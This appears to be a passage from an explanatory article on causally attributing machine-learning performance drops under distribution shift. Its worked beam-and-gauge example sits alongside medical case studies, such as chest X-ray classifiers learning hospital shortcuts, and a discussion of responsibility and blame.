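Part of the failure is attributed to the loads, even though changing them alone does not increase the error. The load cancels out of the predictor's error only while the gauge works. When the gauge is unplugged, half of the load remains in the error, so more variable loads make the error larger.

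Reconnecting the gauge would bring the error back to 0.5, which removes all 2.25 of the rise, not only 1.875. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, call this improvement the *repair gain* and measure it with all other current conditions unchanged. The repair gain for the loads is 0.75. The two gains add up to 3, more than the total rise, because both include the 0.75 that arises only when both changes are present.

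The engineer should therefore reconnect the gauge and leave the loads unchanged. If she can't, she should switch to the load-only predictor, which has an error of 1 at both sites.

### Results on real data

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on records from the American Midwest and tested it on records from the South. They removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to include a change whose source they knew. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 per cent, to the difference in age.

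Adding more older patients to the training data and retraining the model then reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6 per cent. The age share had correctly indicated a useful repair, but it did not equal the repair's effect. The correct values of the shares are also unknown, since the real hospitals differed in other ways too.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The data came from 53 patients at four centres, and seven experts had outlined the lesions by hand. One experiment tested each model against a different expert's outlines, and the other tested it on scans from a different centre. The table gives the average contributions to the change in the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap.

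| What the researchers changed | Contribution of scanning (%) | Contribution of outlining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 8.9 |
| The centre | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 2.6 ± 5.8 |

In both experiments, the method gave the larger share to the right mechanism on average. But every spread is larger than its average, so a hospital shouldn't rely on a single comparison. Gordaliza and colleagues also say the method still needs testing on synthetic data with known answers.

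Averages can hide a failure that affects only some people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes tests that check whether the model's performance has fallen by a large amount for any subgroup and identify which variables explain the fall.

Leest and colleagues consider a harder case, in which engineers must estimate a model's current performance before they know the true outcomes. Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a database error replaces some people's listening counts with zeros, which doesn't affect whether they leave. The table shows how far three methods' estimates were from the model's true F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1.

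| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming people changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| False zeros in half the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both changes occurred, assuming that nothing had changed worked better. Leest and colleagues instead use the data system's logs, where an engineer can find which rows a database error affected, and reproduce each change on older data with known outcomes. This generally improved their estimates of both current performance and how much a repair would help. However, they had introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the engineer had identified them.

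### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

One well-documented failure involves detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt a published classifier, CheXNet, and trained it on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

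The classifier's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. The results from the two original systems were also suspicious, because the classifier did much better on X-rays from both together than on those from either one alone. Its AUC was 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai.

The explanation was that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined X-rays. A network could easily learn such a rule, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two systems. Some images contained a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an NIH image were each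 enough to identify its source.

This showed only that the classifier could have used the hospital in its predictions. To test whether it had, Zech and colleagues intervened on the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the systems.

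| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was more predictive of pneumonia, the classifier appeared better in the systems that supplied its training data but did worse in Indiana. Its performance in the two settings was almost the same when the hospital was not predictive. This is strong evidence that the link between hospital and disease caused at least part of the gap. The size of the effect is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

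Similar failures occurred during the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers on the kind of data that many published models had used, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new sources. The researchers also swapped the markers labelling the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

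Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose the problem, because some misleading correlations exist in many hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a classifier with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Such a classifier may do well wherever doctors use drains, but it is least reliable for the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The paper also cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust, so changing the design alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

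### What caused one particular failure?

Suppose that a beam with a working gauge carries a load of 1 and bends by 2, but the gauge reads −4. The predictor gives −1.5, a miss of 3.5. From the equations, the noise was U = 2 − 1 = 1 for the bending and V = −4 − 2 = −6 for the gauge. The miss is (U − V)/2, so it would have been 0.5 if V had been 0, but still 3 if U had been 0. The gauge's noise therefore caused most of this failure.

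*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) develops this kind of reasoning for unusual events. Its method scores how unexpected each variable's value is given its direct causes, then uses the Shapley rule to divide responsibility for the event. Here the bending is an ordinary one standard deviation from its expected value, while the gauge reading is six standard deviations from its own.

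These methods assume that most mechanisms worked normally. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) explains that otherwise every variable could count as a root cause, making the task ill-defined. The equations also have to hold for extreme values, but learned equations often fail there. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) therefore recommends estimating what would happen if someone set the suspect variable back to a normal value, instead of reconstructing the noise.

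Even correct equations may give only a probability that a fault caused a particular failure. Suppose the gauge is unplugged, the load is 1 and the beam bends by 5. By chance the recorded reading is also 5, so the model predicts 3, which is off by 2. A working gauge would have read 5 + V, but nobody can recover V because the gauge was not measuring anything. The error would have been smaller if V had been between 0 and 8, which has a probability of about one half. The unplugged gauge explains most of the rise in average error, but there is about an even chance that a working gauge would have done no better this time.

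In *Probability of Root Cause*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) formally define the probability that a variable is the root cause of an outcome. They argue that earlier methods either treat any variable with no causes in the graph as the root cause or favour the causes closest to the outcome.

Vinuesa and colleagues' claim about attributing failures therefore holds better for a fall in average performance than for a single failure, because a fall in the average can be divided up when the mechanisms are stable.

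### When the graph is wrong or a variable is missing

Suppose the investigator of the beam's new site has the arrows backwards and believes that the gauge moves the beam and the bending determines the load. If all the noise is Gaussian, this graph fits the records from both sites perfectly, but it gives completely different shares of the 2.25 rise than the correct graph does.

| Mechanism | Share with the correct graph | Share with the arrows reversed |
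|---|---|---|
| Load | 0.375 | −0.48 |
| Bending | 0 | 2.73 |
| Gauge | 1.875 | 0 |

In the reversed graph nothing causes the gauge reading, and its variance is 3 at both sites, so its mechanism appears unchanged. The investigator would therefore take the beam apart and leave the gauge unplugged. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that data that cannot identify the graph cannot identify the shares.

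*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) presents tests that can sometimes show that a graph is wrong from just one unusual event. But the gauge reading of −4 might not rule out the reversed graph. Under that graph, the reading is only 2.3 standard deviations from its average and the bending is 5.7 standard deviations from its expected value, so the investigator could again blame the beam.

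Some methods don't need a full causal graph. *ShapShift* (2026) mentions one that only requires the inputs to be divided into two groups. Such methods can show that the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed, but not which physical mechanism caused the change.

Unmeasured variables cause a different mistake. In the unrecorded heatwave example, the method would attribute the whole rise in the two-input predictor's error to the bending. The beam does now bend differently under load, but it is sound and doesn't need replacing.

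Budhathoki and colleagues' own case study has a similar limit. They used American census data from 1994 to ask why men earned more than women on average, and attributed most of the gap to differences in occupation between men and women with the same level of education. Their graph contained only education, occupation and income, so the result cannot separate the effects of discrimination, caring for relatives and field of study.

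*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relaxes these requirements with neural networks that allow for hidden common causes and a partly known graph. On data from a causal chamber in which the true root cause was hidden, the method recovered the exact set of root causes more often than any competing method. This is encouraging, but few real systems are as well understood as the chambers.

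### From causes to responsibility

Measuring how much each cause contributed to an error does not settle how to divide the liability. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines an action's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the action made the difference. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. After an 11–0 win, each voter has a degree of only 1/6, because five other votes would have to change first. Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees need not add up to a fixed total.

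Several people could therefore each be fully responsible for the same failure. The bad prediction at the new site might not have occurred if the technician had left the gauge plugged in, or if the engineer had excluded the gauge from the predictor.

Blame also depends on what people knew. In an example from *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a technician who didn't know that a predictor used the gauge would deserve less blame than one who had read a warning about it.

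*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that people who accept these definitions may still disagree about which causal model describes the world. If the makers of the beam and the gauge were in dispute, each would have a reason to defend the graph that placed the fault in the other's product. The records of load, bending and gauge reading could not settle the dispute, but a maintenance log showing when someone unplugged the gauge probably would.
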